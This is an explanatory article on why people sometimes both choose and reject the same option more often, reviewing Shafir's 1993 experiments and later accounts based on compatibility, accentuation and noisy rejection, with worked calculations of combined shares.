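# Choosing versus rejecting: why the same option can be both picked and turned down more often

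## Why should choosing one option and rejecting the other give the same answer?

A person who can keep only one of two options can either choose the one they want or reject the one they don't want. The standard theory of choice, on which much of economics rests, treats these as equivalent. In 1993 Eldar Shafir, a psychologist at Princeton University, reported that the same option can be chosen more often when people are asked which to choose and rejected more often when people are asked which to reject. Psychologists have since debated why this might happen and how reliably it does.

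In one of Shafir's problems, a person planning a week somewhere warm over spring break has two reasonably priced options, described briefly in a travel brochure. The first spot has average weather, beaches and nightlife, a medium-quality hotel and medium-temperature water. The second has plenty of sunshine, gorgeous beaches with coral reefs and an ultra-modern hotel, but also very cold water, very strong winds and no nightlife. All participants read the same descriptions. Half said which spot they would prefer, and the other half, told that they could no longer keep both reservations, said which one they would cancel (Shafir, Simonson and Tversky, 1993, *Reason-based choice*).

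### Preference orders and procedure invariance

The argument that choosing and rejecting should give the same answer assumes that a person brings a preference order, or ranking of the options, to the decision. Economists usually require this ranking to be complete and transitive, as the psychologist Paul Slovic explains in *The Construction of Preference*. It is complete if, for any two options, the person prefers one, prefers the other or is indifferent. It is transitive if someone who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. Transitivity doesn't matter with only two holidays to compare, so the argument requires only that the traveller has a ranking of the two spots and bases her answer on it.

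Suppose she ranks the sunny spot higher. If asked which spot she prefers, she names the sunny one, and if asked which reservation to cancel, she names the average one. Both answers send her to the sunny spot, and the two questions are equivalent because she keeps exactly one reservation. They would not be equivalent if she could cancel both and stay at home, or if there were a third spot, because naming one place to drop would then not determine where she goes.

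Under the general principle of procedure invariance, logically equivalent ways of asking should reveal the same preference. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (2012, first published in 1988) compare this with weighing in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*. To find the heavier of two objects, a person can put them on the two sides of a pan balance and see which side goes down, or put each separately on a sliding scale and compare the readings. Both methods should identify the same object as heavier. In this analogy, rejecting amounts to watching the pan that rises instead of the pan that sinks.

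Comparing a preference to a weight is fair only if the preference also exists before anyone measures it. Slovic's paper opens with an old joke about three baseball umpires. The first calls the pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. Slovic sides with the third umpire, arguing that people often construct a preference while they are answering. If so, two questions can produce two preferences, and neither is more real than the other.

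He had experimental evidence for this view. In a study he and Sarah Lichtenstein ran on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, participants considered two bets. The first gave an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24. The second gave a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5. Both bets are worth 9 chips on average, and participants chose them about equally often. Yet when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they priced the second higher about 88% of the time. Even among those who had chosen the first bet, 87% priced the second higher, reversing their preference. Economists were sceptical, and David Grether and Charles Plott designed an experiment with the stated aim of discrediting the result for economics, but the reversals still occurred. Later experimenters eliminated them in market settings with repetition, feedback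 and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

A sceptic can still argue that pricing a bet is a different mental task from choosing one, because the player has to turn a gamble into a sum of money. That objection is weaker for choosing and rejecting. In both tasks, people read the same descriptions and indicate one of two options, so a disagreement between their answers would be hard to blame on arithmetic.

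### Enriched options and the combined share

Shafir (1993), in *Choosing versus rejecting*, calls an option like the sunny spot "enriched" because it has more good features and more bad ones than its rival. The average spot is "impoverished" because its features are middling and give people few reasons to want it or to avoid it. Shafir expected people to respond to the pair differently in the choose frame, where they pick the option they want, and the reject frame, where they name the one they don't want and are left with the other. His explanation was the compatibility hypothesis, under which advantages weigh more when choosing and drawbacks weigh more when rejecting. Under a later rival hypothesis, accentuation, the overall difference between the options counts for more when choosing.

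Most people asked both questions would see the connection and make their answers match, so Shafir gave each question to a different group and compared percentages. The combined share is the percentage who choose an option in one group plus the percentage who reject it in the other. If people treat choosing one option as equivalent to rejecting the other, the combined share is 100%.

Suppose 100 people choose between A and B, and 60 choose A. A second, similar group of 100 is asked which option they would reject. If the change of question doesn't affect how anyone ranks the options, about 60 of the second group also prefer A and so reject B, while the other 40 reject A. The percentages choosing and rejecting A then add up to about 100. If 55 of the second group reject A instead, the sum is 115, and A is both chosen by most of the first group and rejected by most of the second.

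| | Choose A | Reject A | Combined share of A | Choose B | Reject B | Combined share of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tasks mirror each other | 60 | 40 | 100 | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| They do not | 60 | 55 | 115 | 40 | 45 | 85 |

The two combined shares always add up to 200, so B's 85 follows from A's 115 and is not additional evidence. In practice, the frame changes which option most people end up with. When people choose, 60 percent pick A and 40 percent pick B. When they reject, 45 percent keep A and 55 percent keep B.

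A combined share of 115 means that some people's answers must depend on the question. If everyone were asked each question separately, they would fall into four groups. Some would choose A and reject B (*a* percent), and some would choose B and reject A (*b* percent). These two groups are consistent. The rest would name A both times (*m* percent) or B both times (*n* percent). The percentage who choose A is *a* + *m*, and the percentage who reject A is *b* + *m*. Since the four groups add up to 100%, the combined share of A is 100 + *m* − *n*. In the example, then, people who would always name A outnumber those who would always name B by 15 percentage points. At least 15% of people are inconsistent, and there may be more, since 30% always naming A and 15% always naming B would also give 115. A combined share of exactly 100 does not prove that everybody is consistent, because the two kinds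 of inconsistency can cancel out.

If people are equally careless in both tasks, carelessness alone does not move the sum away from 100. If one person in five answers at random, half of those people name A in each task, which adds 10 points to A's figure each time. The attentive 80% add another 80 points across the two tasks, so the sum is still 100. The sum can shift if people are more careless in one task than in the other, or if they tend to tick whichever option comes first. In a companion problem about child custody, Shafir and colleagues guarded against the ticking habit by varying the order of the options.

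Chance also affects the combined share. The holiday problem had 172 participants, or about 86 for each question. With groups that small and percentages like those in the example, the combined share has a standard error of about 7.5 points. A single result of 115 would be two standard errors above 100, which is worth taking seriously but isn't enough to support a theory.

### Settling a choice by finding a reason

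People who have no settled ranking of the options must reach an answer some other way. Shafir and colleagues propose that people facing a hard decision look for reasons that would resolve it and justify it, to themselves or to others. They call this reason-based choice and contrast it with the more usual approach, in which a person assigns each option a value and takes the highest. Values are easy to compare, but conflicting reasons, such as a coral reef on one side and freezing water on the other, can be hard to reconcile. In such cases, the way the question is asked might affect the answer.

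Shafir and colleagues draw part of their evidence from an older experiment by Slovic on gift packages of cash and coupons. One package held $20 in cash and an $18 coupon book. The other held a $32 coupon book and an amount of cash, such as $10, that participants filled in themselves to make the two packages equally attractive. A week later they chose between the packages. If only value mattered, the choices should have split about evenly, but 88% of participants took the package that was better on whichever component, cash or coupons, they considered more important. Shafir and colleagues interpret this as people breaking a tie with an easily defended reason. But filling in the missing amount is itself a way of eliciting a preference, and Tversky and colleagues argued that people give the more important attribute less weight when they match options than when they choose. If so, the packages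 were never quite equal. Slovic sees no great conflict between the two accounts, since going by the more important attribute is a good reason for a choice.

An experiment on buying a CD player is harder to explain by values alone. When a shop offered a popular Sony player at $99 in a one-day sale, 66% of participants said they would buy it and 34% would wait. For another group, the shop also offered a top-of-the-line Aiwa at $169, again well below list price. In that group, 27% chose the Sony, 27% chose the Aiwa, and 46% chose to wait. Someone who prefers the Sony to waiting has no cause to wait because a second bargain is available, but the second bargain does remove an obvious reason for buying either player. The Aiwa may also have suggested that good deals were common and worth waiting for. Amos Tversky and Shafir tried to rule this out by using real goods and no option to wait. They offered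 80 students the chance to swap a $1.50 payment for a prize. When the prize was a metal pen, 75% swapped. When students could choose either that pen or a pair of plastic ones, only 47% swapped for anything.

Shafir and colleagues acknowledge that almost anything can count as a reason, so a theorist can rationalise any decision after the fact, and that people are often wrong about what moved them. They therefore use "reasons" to cover whatever factors affect a decision, including ones the person could not put into words. Because this account is so broad, it needs to be tested by whether it predicts something nobody has yet observed. The comparison of choosing with rejecting was such a test. People deciding which option to take will look for reasons to take one, people deciding which to drop will look for reasons to drop one, and the enriched option offers more of both.

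### The difference from gain/loss framing

The difference between choosing and rejecting is distinct from the familiar effect of describing an outcome as a gain or a loss, in which the question stays the same and only the description of the options changes. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The framing of decisions and the psychology of choice*, gave the standard demonstration of the gain-loss effect. They asked participants which of two programmes they would favour for fighting a disease that threatened 600 lives. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. In this group, 72% chose the first programme. Another group read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that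 600 would. In this group, 78% chose the second programme, although both programmes were the same as before.

In the holiday problem, the descriptions stay the same and the task changes. Slovic classes a gap between choosing and rejecting as a violation of procedure invariance, and gain/loss framing as a violation of description invariance. The two are easy to confuse because psychologists also speak of a choose "frame" and a reject "frame". Shafir and colleagues suspect a common source, since a new description and a new question can each bring different reasons to mind. But the remedies differ. An organiser who rewrites every proposal in neutral language has dealt with gain/loss framing but not with the gap between choosing and rejecting.

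Anyone designing a review that picks one proposal over another must decide what question to ask the reviewers. If procedure invariance fails, the choice of question can change which proposal wins, even if the proposals stay the same. For example, someone designing a review of an AI system's plans must decide whether to ask the reviewer to approve one plan or veto the rest.

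## What did the 1993 experiments find?

Shafir gave Princeton students booklets of written problems. Each student answered two or three choose-or-reject problems, separated by unrelated filler problems that made the pattern harder to notice. In every problem, as in the holiday one, half of the students chose an option and the other half rejected one. All the decisions were imaginary.

The comparison works only if the enriched option gives people more reasons both to want it and to avoid it than the plain option does. Shafir asked 26 judges, and at least 85% of them saw the enriched option that way. He also collected pilot ratings, on paper, of the individual features in a problem about child custody. Shafir and Cheek (2024), in *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later*, report that people in the pilot saw the plain parent's features as neutral and the enriched parent's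 as a mixture of highly positive and clearly negative ones. But the original ratings no longer exist, so nobody can check how close to neutral the plain parent was.

### The custody problem

Participants imagined they were jurors in a sole-custody case after a messy divorce and had to decide based only on a few observations about each parent. Parent A, the plain option, had average income, average health, average working hours, a reasonable rapport with the child and a relatively stable social life. Parent B, the enriched option, had an above-average income and a very close relationship with the child, but also an extremely active social life, lots of work-related travel and minor health problems.

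There were 170 participants. When asked which parent should get custody, 64% named Parent B, and when asked which parent to deny custody, 55% did. The two percentages for Parent B add up to 119, and those for Parent A add up to 81.

Shafir's statistical test is easier to follow with the two groups' answers pooled. The groups were the same size, so half of Parent B's combined share is the percentage of all 170 people who named Parent B, whether to award or deny custody. If denying custody to one parent mirrors awarding it to the other, that percentage should be about 50. It was 59.5, or roughly 101 people. This is 2.48 standard errors above an even split, and chance would produce a gap that large less than 2% of the time.

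A majority of one group awarded custody to Parent B and a majority of the other denied it to the same parent, which is the most striking part of the result but also the least secure. With about 85 people in the denying group, 55% is about 47 votes to 38, which could easily happen if the group's true preference were evenly split. The evidence that the award and denial shares add up to more than 100% is stronger because it draws on both groups. Parent B would get custody from 64% of the people who had to award it but only 45% of those who had to deny it.

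A combined share of 119 means that at least 19% of people would name Parent B both when choosing and when rejecting, give or take the sampling error. The other 81% could all be consistent.

### Six more pairs of options

Shafir gave students six other problems, each with two options. In *Accentuation and compatibility* (2021), Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues compiled the percentages in the table below from his paper and then repeated the experiments. The wording of the reject frame varied by problem. Participants cancelled a holiday reservation, left a course for later, gave up a lottery or an ice-cream flavour, or said which candidate they would not vote for.

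| Problem | Plain option | Enriched option | People | Chose enriched | Rejected enriched | Combined share of enriched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday | Average weather, beaches and nightlife | Sunshine and gorgeous beaches, but cold water, strong winds and no nightlife | 172 | 67% | 48% | 115 |
| Courses | Average course with a reasonable reading list | Extremely interesting reading and a very good professor, but tough and with more class hours | 424 | 75% | 35% | 110 |
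| $150 lottery | 50% chance to win $50 | 80% chance to win $150, 20% chance to lose $10 | 279 | 75% | 50% | 125 |
| $100 lottery | 20% chance to win $50 | 60% chance to win $100, 40% chance to lose $5 | 278 | 77% | 40% | 117 |
| Ice cream | Good flavour | Excellent flavour, high in cholesterol | 359 | 72% | 45% | 117 |
| Candidates | Local businessman who enjoys the outdoors and has children at the local school | Honourable record on the council and a fundraiser for a children's hospital, but bragged about promiscuity and refused to disclose tax records | 398 | 21% | 92% | 113 |

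The enriched option's combined share was above 100 in every row, as in the custody problem. It averaged about 117 over the seven problems, so support for the enriched option was about 17 percentage points lower when people rejected than when they chose. Shafir also extended the experiment to sets of three and six lotteries.

Unlike in the custody case, in none of the six problems in the table did a majority choose an option and a majority reject the same one. The $150 lottery came closest, since three quarters of one group chose it and exactly half of the other group gave it up. In the other five problems, the same option won under both questions, but by a different margin. For example, 67% of participants picked the sunny holiday spot when asked to choose, and 52% kept it when asked to cancel one.

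In the courses problem, unlike the others, the student eventually has to take both courses. Rejecting a course only postpones it, so the student still has to face its drawbacks. This may be why the problem's combined share, 110, is the lowest of the seven, although the differences between the problems are small enough that chance could explain the ranking.

### How strong the individual results are

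The seven results vary in strength. The combined share of the $150 lottery is more than four standard errors above 100%, while the combined shares in the holiday and courses problems are only about two above. In their review article, Shafir and colleagues overstated the holiday result, giving a z-score of 2.83 for the gap between 67% and 52%. With 86 people in each group, the z-score is about 2.0, as Shafir's own paper reported, which is only just significant by the usual standard.

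Chandrashekar and colleagues converted the results to Cohen's d, a measure of effect size on which 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium. Their overall estimate for the original experiments, including the one with three lotteries, was 0.32. They also calculated how many participants were needed for a 95% chance of detecting effects as large as Shafir's. Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues report in *Supplementary Materials for Accentuation and compatibility* that the test of the combined share would need 302 people for the custody problem, 479 for the holiday problem and 1,092 for the courses problem. Shafir had 170, 172 and 424. Only the $150 lottery had more participants than the calculation required. A researcher who repeated one of the other problems with Shafir's sample size could therefore miss a real effect fairly often.

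The problems also weren't fully independent tests, because each student answered two or three of them. A student who was careless with one rejecting question was probably careless with the next. Still, a fluke would have to recur across quite different topics to push all seven combined shares in the same direction.

### Popular and unpopular enriched options

The enriched lotteries are worth much more on average than the plain ones. The $150 lottery is worth $118 and the plain lottery beside it $25, and in the other pair the averages are $58 and $10. Half of the rejecting group still gave up the $150 lottery. A cautious person might dislike the enriched lottery because it is the only one in the pair that can lose money, but the possible loss is just $10 in the first pair and $5 in the second.

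Under compatibility, the possible loss counted for more because these people were rejecting. But an even split could also arise if many of them found the question awkward and answered more or less at random. Ganzach (2025), in *Accentuation explains the difference between choice and rejection better than compatibility*, supposes that 75% of people truly prefer an option and that people answer accurately when choosing, but that noise pulls their answers towards 50% when rejecting. If only 50% keep the option when rejecting, the other 50% reject it, and its combined share is 75 + 50 = 125. This can happen even if nobody weighs drawbacks more heavily when rejecting. Noisy rejection, a version of the accentuation hypothesis, raises the combined share of whichever option is more popular.

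In most of Shafir's problems the enriched option was more popular, so compatibility and noisy rejection both imply a combined share above 100. Ganzach concludes that the 1993 results fit the two explanations equally well. He describes the enriched option as more attractive in every task, which is true of six of the seven two-option problems but not of the candidate problem.

Only 21% of participants voted for the candidate with the honourable record and the undisclosed taxes, but 92% rejected him when the question was whom to vote against. If people simply rejected the candidate they would not choose, the figure would have been about 79%. If rejecting were noisier than choosing, it would have been lower than that, closer to an even split. Compatibility can explain the result, because someone looking for a reason to turn a candidate down has two good ones in his bragging and his tax records.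 Of the seven problems, this one gives the clearest evidence for Shafir's explanation over the noise explanation.

This is a single problem, however, and its two questions may not be exact opposites. A voter can decline to vote for one candidate without voting for the other, whereas someone who cancels one of two reservations keeps the other. Participants may therefore have taken the question about whom not to vote for as asking which candidate was unfit for office. This would draw them to Candidate B's failings for a reason that has little to do with how people reject options in general.

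### Written reasons, repeated questions and rephrasing

In a follow-up with 244 people, participants wrote down the reasons for their decisions. The combined share of the enriched holiday was 116, almost the same as before. For the enriched parent it was 108, which was not significantly different from 100. If people decide by looking for reasons, stating them should not weaken the effect, so the custody result counts slightly against Shafir's explanation. But chance could easily produce a drop from 119 to 108 in samples of this size, so the drop doesn't show that writing down reasons made a difference.

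The main experiments compared separate groups, so they could not show which individuals contradicted themselves. Shafir therefore gave 248 people both versions of a lottery problem. Of these, 22% named the same lottery as the one they preferred and the one they would give up. Among these inconsistent people, 74% named the enriched lottery both times.

These percentages correspond to about 40 people who both chose and rejected the enriched lottery and about 14 who did the same with the plain one. The enriched lottery's choice and rejection percentages therefore add up to about 111, lower than the 117 and 125 that Shafir found for the two lottery pairs with separate groups, perhaps because some people who saw both questions matched their answers. Since 78% of people were consistent, the effect comes from a minority, most of whom both chose and rejected the enriched lottery.

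The lopsided split strongly supports compatibility only if people slip equally often in both tasks, since careless slips would then favour each lottery equally. If people instead make mistakes only when rejecting, anyone who slips will name their preferred lottery twice, so the inconsistent answers will divide in the same proportion as the preferences. About three quarters of people chose the enriched lottery in the main experiments, which is very close to the 74% here. So this follow-up confirms that some individuals choose and reject the same lottery, but it can't separate Shafir's explanation from noisy rejection.

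Shafir also found that 59% of people asked which option to give up rephrased the question as which one they preferred, while only 14% of those asked which they preferred rephrased it as which to give up. Choosing seems to be the more natural way to think about a decision, and many people who have to reject an option first work out which one they want and then name the other.

Such rephrasing should shrink the effect, because someone who turns a rejecting question into a choosing question will probably reject the option they would not have chosen. The gap may therefore be larger than the averages suggest among people who really think in terms of rejecting. But the extra step also allows mistakes, which could produce noisy rejection.

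Rephrasing probably doesn't turn one task completely into the other. If it did, and the same percentages applied to the $150 lottery, 86% of the choosing group and 59% of the rejecting group would really have been choosing. That 27-point difference would have to produce the 25-point gap between the 75% who chose the enriched lottery and the 50% who kept it. This could happen only if nearly everyone who was really choosing took the lottery and nearly everyone who was really rejecting gave it up. But a quarter of the choosing group turned it down, which is too many for this to work.

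### Regret, loss aversion and confusion

Shafir considered several other explanations and did not think they accounted for the pattern. One is that people try to avoid regret. But a traveller who ends up at the sunny spot has the same cold water to regret whether she preferred that spot or cancelled the other one. Regret could produce a difference only if people felt more of it about the option they had named. In that case, people would avoid naming the sunny spot in both frames, for fear of the cold water when choosing and of missing the beaches when rejecting. This would push the combined share of the enriched option below 100, the opposite of what Shafir found.

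Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size, has a similar problem. Someone who must cancel one of two reservations may feel that she already has both. Cancelling the sunny spot then means losing the beaches and being spared the cold water. If losses weigh more than gains, the beaches should matter especially when she is cancelling, and she should be reluctant to give them up. People would then reject the enriched option less often than they would if rejecting were simply the reverse of choosing. Loss aversion might explain why some people dislike a lottery with a possible $10 loss, but that loss is the same whether they are choosing or rejecting.

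Confusion is harder to dismiss as an explanation, but it would require error rates that are hard to believe for students reading a one-line question, both because they are so high and because they differ so much between problems. Someone who misreads "deny" as "award" will name the parent they like best. If most people like the enriched parent best, such mistakes raise the percentage who reject that parent and push the combined share above 100%. In the custody problem, 36% should have denied custody to Parent B if everyone had understood the question and the two tasks mirrored each other. To raise that figure to the 55% that Shafir observed, about two thirds of the denying group would have had to answer the wrong question. The same calculation gives half of the group for the $150 lottery and about a fifth for the courses problem.

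Misreading the question cannot explain the result in the candidate problem. When asked to choose, 79% of people picked Candidate A, so anyone who mistook the rejecting question for a choosing one would usually have named Candidate A, lowering the percentage who rejected Candidate B. But 92% rejected Candidate B, more than the 79% who chose Candidate A.

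## Why might people weigh an option differently when rejecting?

Shafir designed the 1993 problems to test the idea that drawbacks weigh more when people reject than when they choose. Other psychologists later argued that the same results could arise without any shift in weight if people distinguish less sharply between the better and worse options when rejecting. The two explanations predict the same results for most of Shafir's own problems, but different results for enriched options that most people don't want.

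### Compatibility

The term "compatibility" comes from research on reaction times. People press a left-hand key faster and more accurately when a circle appears on the left of a screen than when it appears on the right, because the response matches what they see. Tversky and colleagues applied the idea to decisions, arguing that a piece of information gets more weight when it resembles the answer a person has to give. Chen (2015), in *Selection Versus Rejection*, describes a test of this by Slovic, Dale Griffin and Tversky. Participants saw a company's market value in billions of dollars and its rank by market value, and then predicted one of these figures for the following year. They relied more on each figure when it was the one they had to predict.

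In Shafir's version, the match is between the task and the valence of a feature, meaning how good or bad people judge it to be. An advantage is a reason to take something, so it fits the task of choosing. A drawback is a reason to turn something down, so it fits the task of rejecting. The hypothesis can be written as a formula:

score = advantages + *w* × drawbacks

Drawbacks are negative numbers, and *w* is their weight relative to advantages. Under the compatibility hypothesis, *w* is small when people choose and large when they reject. In either task, people keep the option with the higher score.

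Suppose a traveller gives the sunny holiday spot 8 points for its advantages and −6 for its drawbacks, and gives the average spot 3 and −1. If drawbacks count half as much as advantages when she chooses and twice as much when she rejects, she gets these scores:

| | Advantages | Drawbacks | Score when choosing (*w* = 0.5) | Score when rejecting (*w* = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny spot (enriched) | +8 | −6 | 5 | −4 |
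| Average spot (plain) | +3 | −1 | 2.5 | 1 |

She chooses the sunny spot in one task and cancels it in the other, though her opinion of each spot's features has not changed. Both spots score 2 at *w* = 1, and the result switches only because her weight is below 1 when choosing and above 1 when rejecting. If she used 0.3 for choosing and 0.8 for rejecting, drawbacks would still weigh more when she rejected, but she would keep the sunny spot both times.

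The switching point is the enriched option's extra advantages divided by its extra drawbacks, here 5 divided by 5, or 1. It differs from person to person. A keen diver might give the sunny spot 12 points for its advantages, which raises her switching point to 9 divided by 5, or 1.8. Someone who hates cold water would have a switching point well below 1.

If everyone uses the same two weights, people whose switching point lies between them name the enriched option in both tasks. Everyone else names each option once. The enriched option's combined share is therefore 100 plus the percentage of people in the first group, so it can't fall below 100, however unpopular the option is. On this account, the 19 points above 100 in the custody problem came from participants who were so close to undecided that their preference depended on which question they were asked.

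The formula has trouble explaining the $150 lottery result. If people multiply each amount by its probability, the 80% chance of winning $150 contributes +120, the 20% chance of losing $10 contributes −2, and the plain lottery scores +25. The enriched lottery then scores higher unless *w* is above 47.5, yet half of the rejecting group gave it up. Psychologists usually estimate that losses weigh about twice as much as gains of the same size, which is far below 47.5. Compatibility can explain the result only if the possibility of losing money bothers people out of all proportion to the $10 at stake. That may be true of some people, but it seems unlikely to be true of half the group.

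### The same pattern in judgments of similarity and personality

Shafir's idea had a precedent in the study of similarity. In Tversky and Itamar Gati's *Studies of Similarity* (1978), one group judged which of two pairs of countries was more similar, and another group judged which was more different. When the pairs were West Germany and East Germany, and Ceylon and Nepal, 67% of the first group chose the two Germanys as more similar, and 70% of the second group chose them as more different. These shares add up to 137%, but they would add up to about 100% if people treated the more similar pair as the less different one.

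Tversky and Gati's explanation has the same form as the compatibility formula, with shared features in place of advantages and distinguishing features in place of drawbacks. People give more weight to shared features when they judge similarity, and to distinguishing features when they judge difference. Participants knew much more about the Germanys than about Ceylon and Nepal, so they could think of more features of both kinds for the German pair, which made it the enriched option.

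Carelessness can't easily explain this result. If the second group had thought the Germanys more similar but answered carelessly, the percentage calling them more different would have risen from 33% towards 50%, not to 70%. So people do sometimes weigh the same facts differently when the question is reversed. This doesn't show that they do so when choosing and rejecting, where someone with a clear favourite can answer without considering any features.

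Downs and Shafir (1999) extended the idea to judgments of people. Participants judged well-known figures to be both more confident and more insecure than figures they knew less about. Someone who has followed a politician's career can recall moments of bravado and moments of doubt, but can recall neither for an obscure official. This fits the compatibility account, but confidence and insecurity are not exact opposites in the way that keeping and cancelling a reservation are. A person can be confident on stage and insecure at home, so a participant could give both answers without contradicting herself.

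### Ganzach's job candidates

Two years after Shafir's paper, Yoav Ganzach reported the opposite result. His participants saw job candidates in sets of three. Two resembled Shafir's enriched and plain options, and the third was a filler that was clearly not the intended answer. Some participants selected a candidate and others rejected one. The enriched candidate did better when people rejected than when they selected, so its combined share was below 100.

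In 1995, Ganzach attributed the difference to commitment. An employer has to work with the candidate she accepts but not with the one she turns away, so she pays more attention to candidates' faults when accepting. In the formula, this swaps the weights, making *w* large when choosing and small when rejecting. The traveller would pick the average spot when choosing with *w* = 2, and keep the sunny one when rejecting with *w* = 0.5.

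The argument about commitment is plausible for hiring, but it applies equally to holidays. Someone with two reservations ends up committed to one holiday whether they pick one or cancel the other. Ganzach's design may have made the difference in commitment larger than Shafir's did, because rejecting one of three candidates doesn't settle who gets the job. Commitment can't be the general explanation, since it implies that every enriched option has a combined share below 100%, and Shafir found shares above 100% in all seven of his two-option problems.

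### Accentuation

Douglas Wedell (1997) noticed that most of Shafir's enriched options were more popular than the plain ones in the same pair, while Ganzach's were less popular. He proposed that people favor the more popular option in any pair, whether enriched or plain, more when choosing than when rejecting.

His explanation is that people feel a stronger need to justify choosing an option than rejecting one, and that they justify a decision by finding differences between the options. Looking for differences makes the gap between the options seem larger. When people choose, the enriched option's lead therefore seems larger if it is better overall, and its deficit seems larger if it is worse.

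The traveller's scores show how accentuation differs from compatibility. At *w* = 1, the two spots tie at 2 points each. Compatibility implies the largest effect around such a tie, because a small change in weight is enough to put one spot ahead. Accentuation implies no effect at the tie, because enlarging a gap of zero leaves it at zero. If the sunny spot's drawbacks were −4 instead of −6, it would lead by 2 points, and accentuation would give it more support from choosers than from rejecters. If they were −8, it would trail by 2 points and get more support from rejecters.

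Wedell first tested the idea by pooling Shafir's results with Ganzach's. For each problem, he measured the enriched option's attractiveness by averaging the percentage who chose it and the percentage who kept it when rejecting. He then plotted the option's support in each task against that average. If compatibility is right, the two lines should be parallel, with the choosing line above the rejecting line. If accentuation is right, the choosing line should be steeper and cross the rejecting line near the middle. In the pooled data, the choosing line was steeper.

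Two data sets from different laboratories could differ in many ways besides popularity, so Wedell also ran new experiments. In the main one, students answered 26 problems like Shafir's, in either the choose or the reject frame. He designed the problems so that average support for the enriched option would range from about 30% to 70%. Chen gives the slopes of the lines as 1.20 for choosing and 0.82 for rejecting. If the lines cross at 50%, an enriched option with 70% average support is picked by about 74% of people when choosing and kept by 66% when rejecting, so its combined share is about 108. One with 30% average support is picked by 26% and kept by 34%, so its combined share is about 92.

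In another experiment, Wedell described each potential roommate with four adjectives and again varied whether students chose or rejected. These results also fitted accentuation, and he found no systematic difference between the two tasks in how much weight students gave good and bad traits. This matters because the holiday and custody problems leave people to imagine many of the details, while a list of four adjectives gives them much less to reinterpret when the question changes.

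Wedell's plot can show that choosers and rejecters differ in how sharply they separate the options, but not whether choosing sharpens the difference or rejecting blurs it. The horizontal axis is the average of the two tasks, so the slopes of the two lines must add up to about 2. If one line is steeper than 1, the other must be flatter than 1.

### Noisy rejection

Jing Chen and Robert Proctor (2017), in *Role of accentuation in the selection/rejection task framing effect*, argue that the question of which option to reject is harder to understand and keep in mind than the question of which to choose, leaving less attention for comparing the options. In their account, people therefore make more mistakes when rejecting, which pushes their answers towards an even split. This explanation doesn't require people to feel a stronger urge to justify choosing than rejecting.

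In his 2025 paper, Ganzach turns this into a general rule for the combined share. If 50 + *x* percent choose option A and noise costs it *r* points when people reject, then 50 + *x* − *r* percent keep it and 50 − *x* + *r* percent reject it. Adding the percentage who choose A to the percentage who reject it gives

(50 + *x*) + (50 − *x* + *r*) = 100 + *r*

The same sum for option B is 100 − *r*. If 70% choose A and 60% keep it when rejecting, then 40% reject it and its combined share is 110. B is chosen by 30% and rejected by 60%, so its combined share is 90. The calculation is the same whether A or B is the enriched option.

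The amount of noise needed to get *r* = 10 depends on its source. If the noise comes from rejecters answering at random, half of them must do so, because half of 70% plus half of 50% is 60%. If it comes from rejecters who misread the question and name the option they want, a quarter of them is enough, because three quarters of 70% plus a quarter of 30% is also 60%.

Guessing can also raise A's combined share only so far. Even if every rejecter guessed, only half would reject A, so its combined share could not exceed the percentage who choose it plus 50. In the custody problem that limit would be 114, and Shafir found 119. The difference is small enough to be chance, but almost every rejecter would have to guess for the total to come even that close.

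### Chen's experiments

Chen's Purdue University dissertation, the work behind the 2017 paper, reports seven experiments using 30 problems, including all 26 of Wedell's and four new gambles. In the first, 250 students answered the problems online. Chen discarded about a quarter of the answers, mostly because people had given them too quickly to have read the options. The slopes were 1.30 for choosing and 0.70 for rejecting, a larger gap than Wedell's. Rejecters also took longer, about 28 seconds per problem compared with 25 for choosers.

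Chen then brought 40 other students into the laboratory, where they talked through their decisions with the experimenter beside them. The difference between the two tasks disappeared, with slopes of 1.04 for choosing and 1.00 for rejecting. The recordings suggest that Chen's reminders removed it. Of the 20 students who were supposed to reject, 12 began by treating the first problem as a choice until Chen reminded them of the task, whereas nobody had reminded the students in the online experiment.

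The same recordings contain the best support for compatibility in Chen's work. Across the 30 problems, rejecters mentioned an average of 11.8 drawbacks and choosers 9.5. However, the two groups mentioned advantages about equally often (15.6 and 16.0), whereas the full version of compatibility implies that choosers should mention more. Despite mentioning more drawbacks, rejecters kept the enriched options about as often as choosers picked them, so people may mention a drawback without giving it much weight. With only 20 people in each group, though, the study could have missed a modest shift in decisions.

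In the third experiment, with 604 workers from the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk and 601 students, Chen tried to remove the confusion. The instructions put the word "choose" or "reject" in bold red, and each person answered 15 problems instead of 30. Participants first answered a practice question with a certain gain of $60 and a certain loss of $60, and saw a warning if they got it wrong. Among the workers, 48 of the 302 people asked to reject an option rejected the gain, while 5 of the 302 asked to choose an option chose the loss. Among the students, the figures were 31 of 299 and 4 of 304.

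The effect shrank but remained. The slopes were 1.07 and 0.93 for the workers, and 1.18 and 0.82 for the students. Chen concluded that the effect comes partly from confusion and partly from a real difference in how well people discriminate.

The noise calculation is a reason for some caution about the second half of that conclusion. If a fixed percentage of rejecters read a question backwards and choosers never do, the rejecting slope divided by the choosing slope equals 1 minus twice that percentage. To produce the observed gaps, the percentage of rejecters answering backwards would have to be about 23% in the first experiment, about 7% among the workers in the third experiment, and about 15% among the students. These figures are rough, but they are not far from the 16% of workers and 10% of students who failed the practice question when asked to reject. Chen left out the few people who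 could not say at the end which task they had been doing, but someone who knows she is supposed to reject can still slip on particular problems, especially when one option is obviously nicer than the other.

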